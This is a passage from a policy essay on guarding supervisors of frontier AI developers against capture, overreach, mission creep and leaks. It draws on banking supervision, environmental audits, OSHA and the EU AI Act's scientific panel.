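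Comparing results across developers also requires fairly few additional resources, since the supervisor already has most of the information. The main drawback is that developers will trust the supervisor less, because they will worry that officials might reveal their methods to competitors. Officials should therefore compare results inside the agency and tell each developer only how its own practice falls short.

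#### Overlapping agencies

Two agencies are harder to capture than one, but the banking evidence shows that sharing supervision between them can weaken it. Before the 1994 law, many banks faced federal and state examiners in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient when the two began taking turns. Shared responsibility can also delay action. A congressional investigation partly blamed inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies for the failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history.

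For AI, a second agency should therefore see serious findings at the same time as the first and be able to act alone. This would duplicate some work and create another copy of sensitive files. It would also need a second group of people who understand frontier models, and there may not be enough of them.

#### Peer review

In peer review, outsiders check the supervisors' work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with environmental auditors in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much the rechecking achieved alone.

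Reviews of SVB's supervision show how much it matters who conducts them. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the staff who wrote Barr's review hadn't directly supervised the bank, but they still worked for the Federal Reserve. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review from an outside firm, Starling, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* presents that review as more objective.

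In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence, saying it appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve official who had led the 2019 loosening of bank rules. A second committee letter, from July, cites a Politico report that the contractor had asked for more time and new terms.

Both reviews also began after the bank had failed. A supervisor of AI developers should let outside reviewers choose a random sample of its open findings every few months, while there is still time to act on them.

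#### Appointed dissenters

Wills also mentions hiring people with different outlooks and appointing a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups produced better ideas when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Hiring real sceptics is therefore the better option. They will slow some decisions, so the team leader must be able to act without unanimous agreement, which SVB's supervisors found difficult.

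### A formal role for the public

Ayres and Braithwaite called the role they proposed for public-interest groups "tripartism", because it adds a third party to the relationship. Tripartism makes capture less valuable, since the group can go to court if officials don't act. Suppose a developer would save €100 million if officials didn't order a delay. If an outside group has a 40% chance of forcing the delay anyway, winning over the officials is worth only €60 million on average.

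A company could also try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival group could take it from one that had grown too friendly with the company. A group might also be so hostile that it ruins the cooperation between developer and regulator, and competition for the role doesn't solve that problem as well.

American workplace safety regulation has a similar arrangement, in which workers can have a representative accompany government inspectors and unions help them use this right. *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) found that unionised workplaces had more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties. This suggests that a well-informed third party can make a regulator stricter, although unions may be more common in dangerous workplaces.

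The EU already has a limited independent check on its AI supervisor. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and can ask the Commission to request information from the model's developer. But the panel has no right to join talks with developers or take enforcement action. The Commission could strengthen the panel by giving a few security-cleared members access to serious adverse findings and publishing how many alerts the AI Office has acted on. Only a few members should have access, because each additional one would make developers a little more reluctant to share findings.

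### The opposite risks

#### Arbitrary demands

Wills also warns that supervisors could use their powers too vigorously and hold back useful innovations. An official who dislikes a company could demand test after test until it misses its launch date. The Federal Reserve recognises a similar trade-off in banking, where more forceful oversight may make the system more resilient but could also add burdens or hinder lending.

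The usual safeguards are published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. The AI Act has some of these, since formal requests must state their purpose and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. Appeals may not help much against informal pressure. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Hill, 2015) found that American banks seldom appeal against their examiners' decisions. A bank may accept a bad decision rather than annoy officials it will deal with for years.

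Too many safeguards can produce the deference they are meant to prevent. SVB's supervisors spent months gathering evidence partly because they thought they needed more. For AI, officials should be able to order a short delay on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. The order would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless officials justified it in writing to a reviewer, so a bad decision would delay the developer by two weeks at most.

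#### Growing scope

Supervisors with no limits on what they can ask about will face pressure to cover every issue. AP reports that the AI Office's work already ranges from labels on AI-generated images and sexually explicit fakes to cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a scandal over fake images took up ten of the 38 new staff, the office would lose about a quarter of that added capacity.

Wills would limit supervision to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. This only works if those regulators exist and have enough money, because politicians will otherwise hand the remaining risks to whoever already has access to the developers. A separate team and budget for severe risks would at least let people see when staff are diverted.

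#### Leaks

In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, told Congress that hackers had read staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back what they sent to the agency electronically. A leak can therefore expose secrets and also make companies less willing to share information with their supervisor.

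An AI supervisor can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping fewer sensitive files. Besides examining model weights at the developer's offices, officials could read dangerous test results there and take away only their conclusions. The supervisor should also log who opens each file it keeps and promptly tell the developer about any unauthorized access. The developer would need to keep the originals unchanged for several years so that reviewers could check what the officials had seen.
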